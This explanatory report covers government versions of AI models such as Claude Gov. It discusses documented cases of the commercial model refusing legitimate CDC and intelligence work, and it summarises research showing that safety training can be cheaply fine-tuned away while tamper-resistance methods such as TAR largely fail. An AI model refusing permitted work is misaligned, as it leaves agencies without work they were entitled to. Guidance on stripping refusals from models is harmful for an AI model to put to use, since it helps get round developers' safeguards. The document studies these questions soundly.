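A developer can change its usage policy for an agency by signing a new agreement, but the model may still refuse work that the agreement permits. To change what the model refuses, the developer normally fine-tunes it. The developer collects prompts that the model wrongly refused, writes the answers it should have given, and trains the model on those pairs. The training data also includes prompts that the model should still refuse, because otherwise it may learn to answer everything. Everyone who uses the fine-tuned copy gets the new behaviour, whatever their contract says.

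### Claude Gov

US agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the California court's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March 2026. Until Claude Gov arrived in March 2025, they probably used a model that Anthropic had trained for the general public.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists four improvements: the models refuse less when they handle classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Only the change in refusals loosens the model's restrictions, while the others make it more useful for the same work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models as saying that they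 can run in top-secret environments.

Anthropic does not explain why its ordinary models refused to work with classified material, but the likely reason is that they treated it as leaked. A document marked "secret" on the public internet probably has leaked, but such markings are routine on a classified network, where users have clearances. The text looks the same in both places, so the developer has to give the model a different assumption about who is asking.

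| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | More frequent with classified information | Less frequent with classified information |
| Runtime safeguards | Detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but still bars mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
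| Access | General public | Users in classified environments, according to Anthropic's announcement |

Claude Gov is also less restricted because its runtime safeguards are weaker, though Anthropic's announcement does not mention this. If the model does not refuse a prompt, no Anthropic filter will block it.

By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an adversary's computers) and "certain intelligence collection", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's summary of the policy doesn't explain how broad that last category is. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, adds weapons development to the list. Amodei says agencies also used Claude for operational planning, modelling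 and simulation.

Claude Gov may have spread beyond classified networks. According to the California court, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver it to all three branches of government. If these were the same models as those on classified networks, Anthropic was offering a version built for intelligence work to people who mostly do other work.

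The two remaining bans are contractual, and trained refusals would be a poor substitute for the one on mass surveillance. Amodei points out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI can combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of someone's whole life. An analyst might have a good reason to do this for one suspect. But a program could send the same prompt a million times with a different name in each, and the model would receive each one as a separate, ordinary-looking request. Noticing the pattern would require looking at the traffic as a whole, which Anthropic cannot do.

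### Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. These include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting values such as privacy and political freedom, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who is quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Separately, Anthropic has made Claude unable to do certain tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

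It is unclear whether the constitution applies to Claude Gov. The appeals court was describing Claude in general. The California court said only that Claude Gov has some of the same protections as the commercial version, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov doesn't mention a constitution. Anthropic could have trained Claude Gov on the same principles and added examples of classified work, or written different principles for it.

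Principles trained into a model remain in its weights after a contract ends, so a model trained to respect political freedom might refuse to draw up a list of protesters, even for an agency that had stopped following the usage policy. However, the same training could interfere with ordinary intelligence work, much of which invades people's privacy.

The block on weapons raises a similar difficulty. When Anthropic announced its Pentagon agreement, it said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was expanding access to Claude, which would help research on nuclear deterrence and other subjects. A model that refused everything related to nuclear weapons would be useless for some of that research. A developer supplying such a laboratory therefore has to decide which work related to nuclear weapons the model may help with.

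### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The best-documented refusals of legitimate government work happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. They came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov and did not involve the military.

According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, probably the CDC. The California court did not say what was in the prompts. The CDC studies dangerous pathogens, and an epidemiologist and someone planning an attack could ask the same question about how a virus spreads. Claude's block on biological weapons may therefore have stopped some ordinary public-health research.

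It is also unclear which part of the system caused the refusals. The commercial version has runtime safeguards that sometimes intervene, so a filter might have stopped the prompts before the model answered. Anthropic could adjust a filter fairly quickly. If the refusals came from the weights, Anthropic would have had to supply a different model or find instructions that changed the existing model's behavior.

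Anthropic told the court that it worked promptly on the problem once it learned of it. But in an email from its negotiations with the Pentagon, which the court dates to between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved". So part of the problem lasted until at least December 2025. Both statements could be true if Anthropic learned of the refusals late.

The California court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was dissatisfied with the fix. The incident is good evidence that a developer can't foresee every legitimate use of its model. The CDC was not using Claude Gov, so the incident is weak evidence about that model. If anything, it supports making special versions for agencies with unusual work.

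### The refusals cited in the appeal

The D.C. Circuit gave the refusals more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The quoted phrase could refer to several agencies or to several prompts at one agency.

PJ Media reports that the appellate record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. This list should be treated as unconfirmed, because the opinion's opening summary does not name these tasks and the article repeats an incorrect claim that Judge Henderson, who dissented, wrote for the majority.

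If the list is right, it fits the changes Anthropic said it made in Claude Gov. Intelligence analysts routinely read about violence, and a model trained for the public might mistake an intercepted threat for a request for help making a threat. PJ Media describes the refusals before it mentions Claude Gov, which it says Anthropic developed to handle more national-security work, so the refusals may date from the months when agencies had only the commercial model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that Anthropic later resolved the problems the court cited.

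There is some evidence that Claude Gov performed well. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, and the California court listed this among the undisputed facts. However, this is Anthropic's own account of its customers' feedback, and it fits poorly with the CDC's experience.

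The majority was concerned about future changes to Claude as well as past refusals. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A low refusal rate in the current model would not remove that fear, because Anthropic could train the next one differently.

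### Government products from other companies

A government label on a product does not show that anyone has retrained the model. ChatGPT Mil, Grok and Gemini are cleared for GenAI.mil, but the clearance covers how a cloud system protects data, and an ordinary commercial model could run on a cleared system. Neither that clearance nor the May 2026 agreements for classified networks show how often a model refuses requests.

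OpenAI's Pentagon deal is the most useful comparison. By its own account, OpenAI made concessions mainly on the usage policy and kept control of the runtime safeguards, whereas Anthropic kept two contractual bans but has no control over the safeguards. OpenAI promised to include safety training, but that promise still allows it to make a model that refuses less. Biddle reported for The Intercept in 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse.

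An agency that finds Meta's openly published Llama too cautious can retrain it without asking Meta for a government version.

### The case for fewer refusals

Refusals make more mistakes among vetted users, simply because fewer of those users mean harm. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and, by mistake, 2% of legitimate ones. If 1 in 100 prompts from the public is harmful, then 10,000 prompts contain 100 harmful ones, and the model refuses 90 of them. It also refuses 198 of the 9,900 legitimate prompts, so about 31% of its refusals are correct:

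90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose that only 1 in 10,000 prompts from cleared staff is harmful. The model still refuses about 200 legitimate prompts, but on average it catches only 0.9 harmful ones:

0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.004

More than 99% of the refusals are now mistakes, although the model has not changed. These figures are invented, but the share of refusals that are mistakes does rise whenever vetting removes most of the people who would misuse a model.

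Mistaken refusals can also do more harm in a military operation than in an office. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a model that a mission depends on. The worry is reasonable, even though Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. A commander who can't predict when a model will refuse has to plan as if it might be unavailable.

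The argument is much weaker when the agency itself is the source of the harm. Vetting may catch a rogue employee, but it does not stop a surveillance programme that the agency's leaders have ordered. Even if harmful prompts are very rare on a government network, they might do more damage than all the ones a public chatbot receives, because a government can detain or kill people based on an answer.

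Training a model to refuse less also doesn't make it more accurate. In its closing passage, which RedState reprints, the appeals court contrasts the danger of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation with the danger of an unconstrained one "hallucinating inappropriate targets". Reducing refusals may lower the risk of a shutdown, but it won't teach the model to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

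### Who tests the government version

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a commercial model and publish the results. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, use public benchmarks and assessments, including a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, to describe what frontier models can do and where they fall short. Outside researchers can't test a model that runs only on classified networks.

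Anthropic says that Claude Gov underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all its Claude models, but its announcement gives no results. It is also unclear what "the same" means. Claude Gov would do worse on a test that counts an answer about classified material as a failure, because Anthropic built it to give such answers. For any such test, Anthropic must have either changed the pass mark or accepted a worse score.

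The Pentagon and outside cloud companies run tests before each deployment that should reveal whether the model does its job. The California court's description of these tests does not mention checking whether the model complies with requests it should refuse. The Pentagon has less reason than an outside researcher to check for this, since its complaint was about refusals.

Anthropic could fill part of this gap without revealing secrets by running the same unclassified prompts through commercial Claude and Claude Gov and publishing how often each model refuses legitimate requests and how often it answers harmful ones. If Claude Gov refused fewer legitimate requests and answered no more harmful ones, outsiders would have good evidence that the retraining was narrow. That evidence would apply only to the model as Anthropic delivered it, because an agency that can edit the weights could change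 both rates afterwards.

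## Does safety training survive when the holder can modify the weights?

A model's refusals rarely survive if the holder can modify the weights and wants to remove the refusals. In published experiments, researchers removed most of a model's refusals at little cost, while the model kept nearly all of its abilities. Developers get more lasting protection by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but a government may already have that knowledge in its own files.

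Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers can't modify closed ones. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can modify published weights. A government that can open a closed model's weights file is technically in the same position, whatever its contract permits.

### Why a model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities

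During pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, a model acquires languages, facts and skills by learning to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Safety training comes later, uses much less data, and mostly affects when the model uses what it has already learned. A model that refuses to explain how a nerve agent works therefore usually still has the chemistry in its weights. Both stages adjust the same weights, so a holder can adjust them again, and there is no separate safety component that the developer could lock.

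*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. If so, a holder who removes the refusals removes only a thin layer and keeps most of the model's abilities.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training survives nine kinds of modification in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each pairing of model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They graded the answers from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

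Every model scored above 0.74 after its worst modification. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of them were not very safe to begin with (Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before modification), so the modification doesn't always account for most of a high final score.

Larger models were no harder to change. With 64 training examples, Hossain and colleagues brought a 32-billion-weight model to a score of 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight model to 0.93. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-weight versions did after the same kind of modification. Two models are a small sample, though, and the biggest frontier models are much larger than either.

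The 10% limit matters because careless modification can ruin a model. When the researchers ignored the limit and maximised harmful answers, the general score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18%. An agency that did the same would have a model that answered any request but did most tasks badly. It could avoid this by testing several versions and keeping the best.

An agency could also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests. An agency that trains a model on its reports to teach it the house style might end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, and it would probably not notice unless it tested for this.

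Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried removing the model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% and that the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) altered a military-tuned version of the smaller gpt-oss-20b to remove its refusals. Its answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%.

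### Training a model to resist modification

Developers would like refusals that a holder cannot train away. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR that works in two phases. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, for example one that stops the model from producing knowledge useful for weapons. The developer then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how well the safeguard holds up, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

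total loss = a × (safety loss after simulated attacks) + b × (loss on ordinary material)

The first term rewards weights that remain safe after an attack. The second term keeps the model useful. Without it, a developer could get perfect resistance by filling the file with random numbers. The developer chooses a and b to balance the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples). They tested the method against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps. They had claimed up to 5,000 in an earlier version of the paper.

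The earlier claim did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the code from Tamirisa's team to repeat three of the original attacks on the protected model that team had released. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. In the original paper, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi's team ran each attack five times with different random choices, and the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

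Tamirisa's team had reported a real outcome, since their original results were within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. But a defence that only sometimes works is little use against someone who can try again. Qi's team found the same weakness in another method, RepNoise. In some runs, the model it protected was almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

TAR also damaged the model. The newer of the two versions that Qi's team tested would be of little use to an agency, because its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave nonsensical answers to innocent biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It had also become more willing to answer harmful questions on other subjects.

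Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a safe, which might certify that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would have to state the attacker's budget. A developer would learn little about a government's chances from a rating based on a few hundred training steps, because a government can keep training for as long as it likes.

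Newer methods have not done much better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models and found that none resisted the full set of modifications while leaving the model useful. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After that attack, Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.07 with a defence called Booster, compared with 0.56 without it. This kind of training might therefore protect against a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident, even if it doesn't stop one who means to remove them.

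### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so a holder has less to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did far worse on WMDP-Bio questions, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

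The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (fragments of text) about those subjects, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the models this knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

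Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping related subjects such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got bigger, which is encouraging for frontier developers, though a frontier model is hundreds of times larger than any they trained.

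The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford report a smaller advantage on the second measure, with their filtered models ten times more robust to fine-tuning than models treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

Training data has to be filtered thoroughly. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. The remaining data was evidently enough for gpt-oss to learn the biology tested.

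Filtering also works for only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can suppress precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents. It seems to have much less effect on general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to a harmful request, which don't depend on any particular fact. When the team tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content, the models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. This distinction is a hypothesis, but it fits the other experiments. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove the refusals a developer trained into a model, but it is much harder to restore the knowledge needed to grow a particular virus if the model never had it.

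### Comparing the costs

The *Deep Ignorance* figures allow a direct comparison between training a model and fine-tuning it. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per weight for every token of training text. The original training used 550 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning used 305 million:

training: 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

fine-tuning: 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

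The fine-tuning therefore took about 0.06% of the computation. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it ran for about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200.

Removing refusals takes far less training than that large fine-tune, which failed to undo the filtering. If each of the 64 examples that Hossain's team used had 1,000 tokens and the training went through them ten times, the total would be 640,000 tokens, or about 1/860,000 of the 550 billion. The team tried 30 settings to find a good one, and all 30 attempts together would come to about 1/29,000. The example length and the number of passes are guesses, but either could be ten times higher without making the job expensive.

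It is less clear how the cost grows for the largest models. The same forum post says its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance to modification changes with model size, but one recent figure suggests the cost stays low. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an explainer, reports that in April 2026 Yong and colleagues spent $500 fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and cut its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The explainer is a second-hand source, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

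The main expense in teaching a model knowledge it lacks is probably the data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

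### What a state adds

The attacker in most of these experiments is a small team with a few chips. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker closer to a state, with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

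The modified model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 model on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the rest. On a set of outside tests, the two were about equal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" level of risk in biology, chemistry or hacking. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats.

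OpenAI had an interest in the answer because it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, but it used its best training methods and published results showing that the model's refusals failed completely. The reassuring finding is about how capable gpt-oss could become. It does not apply to a government that holds a stronger model, because that model would keep all of its greater abilities after losing its refusals.

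A developer could find out what such a model would do by removing the refusals itself and testing the result before delivery. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were testing comprehensively for the risks that remain once safeguards are removed. OpenAI's study, published a month later, did much of this testing for gpt-oss. The same test would make sense for a closed model delivered to an agency that can access its weights.

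A government can also overcome the shortage of good data. A nuclear weapons laboratory has documents that no developer could have included in pretraining, and staff who can judge whether a model's answers are right. It may not need to fine-tune at all. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions on the missing subjects when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering therefore protects better against someone who steals the weights than against an agency that already has the missing material.

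Filtering offers even less protection against the uses that Anthropic tried to rule out. Mass surveillance needs a model that can read messages, match names and summarise what it finds, and a developer can't filter out those abilities without ruining the product. The only protection in the weights is the model's trained refusal to help with surveillance, and the experiments show that a holder can remove this kind of behaviour cheaply.

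A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a state either. Los Alamos already runs o3 on its own supercomputer, and the fine-tuning in these studies needed a tiny fraction of the computing power that a developer uses for training. Expertise might be more of an obstacle. Wallace's team used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and an agency that received only the weights would have to build or adapt one. That could make it harder to greatly improve a model at a specialist task, but a modest team should be able to remove refusals.

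Safety training is harder to remove if a cloud company holds the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service. Hossain and colleagues note that the company can then screen the training examples, change how the training works or repair the model afterwards. It can do none of this once the customer runs the training on its own machines. A developer that wants its safety training to last therefore has a reason to prefer the cloud, if the cloud company agrees to use these measures and the government does not make it stop.

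None of these experiments involved a government removing a supplier's safety training. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute helped fine-tune the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but the team had trained those models and added the safeguards itself. An agency that removed a supplier's safety training on a classified network would have little reason to announce it, and a developer that cannot see the prompts or answers would have no direct way to find out.

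## What rights does procurement law give a government in the weights?

When an agency buys a commercial model, it usually gets only the rights in the developer's licence. If that licence forbids retraining, an agency that trains away the model's refusals breaks its contract. The agency gets broader rights by default if the model does not count as a commercial product, especially if public money paid for its development. Officials wrote those defaults long before large language models existed, and it is still unclear how they apply to weights.

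### Who paid for the development

Data rights are the rights the government obtains under a contract to use, copy, modify and disclose software and technical data. They work as a licence, so the contractor keeps whatever rights it has not granted. The relevant rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers federal agencies generally, and the Pentagon's supplement to it, the DFARS.

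The Pentagon has rewritten its part of these rules. Since 1 February 2026, its contracting officers have used the text in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* instead of the published regulation. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). Judging by the titles, the new clause 252.227-7989 combines the old clauses 252.227-7013 (technical data) and 252.227-7014 (software), and the new clause 252.227-7990 replaces 252.227-7015 (technical data about commercial products).

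For software that is not commercial, the government's licence generally depends on who paid to develop it:

- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights. It may use, change and publish the software "in any manner, and for any purpose whatsoever", and could hand it to the developer's competitors.
- If both sides paid, the government gets government purpose rights. It may do anything with the software internally but can share it outside only for government work. After five years, unless the parties agree on another period, these rights become unlimited.
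- If the developer paid for everything, the government gets restricted rights. It may run the program on one computer at a time, make backup copies and modify the program. It can share the program with contractors only for certain purposes, such as emergency repairs.

Even restricted rights would give an agency a lot of freedom with a model. The agency could modify the model, which would presumably include fine-tuning. The rights limit use to one computer, but they don't limit the purposes. Contracting officers are not allowed to accept lesser rights, so a developer selling a noncommercial model would struggle to forbid retraining or impose a usage policy, even if it had paid for all the training itself. The one-computer limit, however, would be too strict for a frontier model, which runs across many processors at once. The contract would have to relax the limit before anyone could use the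 model.

The accounting can also work against developers. If an agency pays a fixed price of $5 million for a new program and the developer spends $8 million on it, the extra $3 million does not count as private funding under the Pentagon's rules, so the government still gets unlimited rights.

Civilian agencies use a different clause, FAR 52.227-14, which generally gives the government unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under the contract.

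### Commercial software comes with the seller's licence

The funding rules do not apply to commercial software. Pentagon buyers must acquire it under "the licenses customarily provided to the public", unless a licence is inconsistent with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. The general federal rule, FAR's *12.212 Computer software* (2025), is nearly identical.

The older wording, in DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, gives the government "only the rights specified in the license". The 2026 text drops "only" but adds that no contract clause governs these rights, so the change probably makes little difference. An agency that wants more rights has to negotiate for them, and a contracting officer may not require the seller to give them up.

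This preference for ordinary commercial terms comes from Congress. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade groups filed in Anthropic's appeal, describes its history. Since 1994, agencies have had to buy commercial products where practicable. Agencies may add only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that fit standard commercial practice. The groups' members sell to the government on these terms and want to keep doing so, but the statute the groups quote supports them on this point.

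The two exceptions still leave room for argument. A licence that makes the customer cover the seller's legal costs without limit conflicts with the law against spending money that Congress has not appropriated. A ban on mass surveillance does not conflict with procurement law, because no procurement law entitles an agency to every lawful use of a product. The Pentagon would have a stronger argument that a model with such limits does not meet its needs. It could then negotiate or buy from someone else, but the rule does not let it take the missing rights.

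Agencies can also override parts of a standard licence when they sign the contract. According to SamSearch, a procurement website, contracting officers should follow FAR guidance by checking a vendor's standard agreement for conflicts and making the contract's own terms prevail. The guidance also covers when to use FAR 52.227-19, an optional clause for commercial software licences.

Software counts as commercial if the seller has licensed it to the public or offered to, or if it is a minor modification of software that qualifies. Ordinary Claude easily meets this test. Whether Claude Gov does is less clear, because Anthropic makes it for government customers. A modification is minor if it does not significantly alter the software's nongovernmental function, or if sellers customarily provide modifications of that type. Developers often fine-tune models for business customers, so Claude Gov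 probably qualifies. If it did not, Anthropic would lose the protection of its own licence and the government would get at least restricted rights, including the right to modify the model.

### Are weights software, a database or technical data?

The commercial-software rule helps a developer only if its weights are software. The Pentagon defines a computer program as "a set of instructions, rules, or routines" that can make a computer perform a specific operation. A weights file contains numbers rather than instructions in the ordinary sense. The instructions are in the inference program, which uses those numbers in multiplication. However, the Pentagon's definition of software also covers algorithms, formulae and related material that would enable someone to reproduce the software, and nobody could reproduce a model without its weights.

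A lawyer could also call the weights a database, which the Pentagon defines as a "collection of data recorded in a form capable of being processed by a computer". Weights fit that definition literally, although nobody can look up a fact in them as they could in an ordinary database. The Pentagon excludes databases from its definition of software and has no separate licence for them. Weights classed as a database would therefore probably count as technical data, a broad category of recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature".

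Whether weights count as software or technical data matters most when a developer delivers the file. If a commercial model's weights are software, the licence can forbid retraining, copying to other agencies and any use the developer objects to. If they are technical data about a commercial product, the Pentagon's default rights are to use, modify and copy them within the government, with no usage policy attached. An agency could then claim a right to fine-tune the model even if the developer's licence forbade it. With a few exceptions, the Pentagon may not show the weights to outsiders without permission. It also may not use them to manufacture more of the product, though it is unclear whether running a second copy would count as manufacturing.

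Classifying weights as technical data would not help an agency obtain them. The Pentagon's policy is to acquire only the technical data that a seller customarily provides to the public, and developers of closed models do not provide their weights. An agency might be able to demand the results of fine-tuning under one of the few exceptions, which covers data describing modifications that the government paid for.

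Software is the most natural of the three labels for the weights, because developers license a model and its running code as one product, and that product does nothing useful without the weights. A careful developer would still define the weights as commercial software in the contract.

If a contractor delivers noncommercial software without a restrictive marking, the Pentagon presumes that it may release the software freely. The contractor has six months to ask for permission to add the marking, and the government is not liable for anything it disclosed in the meantime. A developer that forgets to mark a weights file could therefore lose control of the model.

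### Copyright in weights

The law is also unsettled on whether anyone can own a copyright in weights. US copyright protects original expression by a human author, but an optimisation procedure calculates the billions of numbers in a model, so nobody chooses them. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, designed the network and steered the training, much as a photographer controls a picture that a camera records. The comparison is a bit strained, because a photographer can roughly predict how the picture will look, while a developer cannot predict any particular weight.

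The Pentagon's standard terms for noncommercial software include a copyright licence to copy the software and, through the right to modify it, to make derivative works. A fine-tuned model would be a derivative work if the original model were protected by copyright. If it were not, copyright law would not stop an agency from copying or retraining the model, and the developer would have to rely on its contract and trade-secret law.

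Those protections are weaker against outsiders, who have not signed the contract, and a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public. The Pentagon's rules partly fill this gap for noncommercial software. Before an outside company receives a restricted program, it must either sign a nondisclosure agreement that the developer can enforce directly or hold a government contract with a similar clause.

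### Three versions of one model

Suppose a developer delivers a commercial model's weights to a Pentagon agency under an ordinary procurement contract, and suppose the weights count as software.

If the agency uses the model off the shelf, the licence determines what rights it has in the weights. A developer would probably let the agency run the model and keep backups, but forbid retraining and require deletion when the licence ends. The agency could give its contractors access only if the licence allowed it. *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses* (Felder, 2024) notes that sellers have particular difficulty detecting unlicensed use by government users. Detection would be even harder if the model ran on a classified network that the developer could not monitor.

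Now suppose the agency pays the developer to fine-tune the model. If the result still counts as commercial, paying for the work does not by itself give the agency any extra rights, because the funding rules do not apply. It would have to negotiate those rights before signing. If the changes go beyond a minor modification, the funding rules do apply, and the Pentagon looks at the smallest part of the software that it can practicably separate. The developer paid for the original and the agency paid for the change:

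fine-tuned weights = original weights + change

Whether the original weights can be separated from the changes depends on how the developer trains the model. Full fine-tuning shifts nearly every weight slightly, and the developer delivers one file of numbers, each the sum of an original weight and its change. Another common method leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small add-on file called an adapter. For a layer with 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or about 67 million, the adapter might consist of two 8,192 × 16 grids holding about 262,000 numbers in total, 0.4% as many as the layer. The agency could have unlimited rights in the adapter and only restricted rights in the original weights.

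With full fine-tuning, the agency could argue that the file is a single product with mixed funding. If that argument succeeded, the agency would get government purpose rights in the whole model after paying a tiny share of its development cost, and those rights would normally become unlimited after five years. The developer has the better argument, because the Pentagon treats a program as developed once it has run successfully and passed enough testing, and the original model had done both before the agency paid anything. Still, a developer with a frontier model at stake would be wise to use an adapter or settle the question in the contract.

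In the last case, the agency does the fine-tuning itself. It needs permission to modify the model, and for a commercial model that permission has to come from the licence. Its training examples remain its own, and it could probably keep an adapter, but the adapter is useless without the original weights. A fully fine-tuned copy still consists mostly of what the developer supplied, so a duty to delete the model would presumably cover that copy.

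The table shows what the agency may do in each case, assuming it has negotiated no special terms.

| Version | Copy | Modify | Share with contractors | Keep afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | As the licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows |
| Developer fine-tunes, still commercial | As the licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Only if the licence allows |
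| Developer fine-tunes, no longer commercial, change separable | Change: freely. Original: backups and similar copies | Yes | Change: freely. Original: for certain purposes | Yes, the standard licence is irrevocable |
| Agency fine-tunes a commercial model | As the licence allows | Only if the licence allows | Adapter: probably. Original: only if the licence allows | Examples and probably an adapter |

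In the first two cases the developer keeps its right to copy, modify and sell the model. In the third it also keeps its rights in the original, but it cannot stop the government from giving the change to a competitor.

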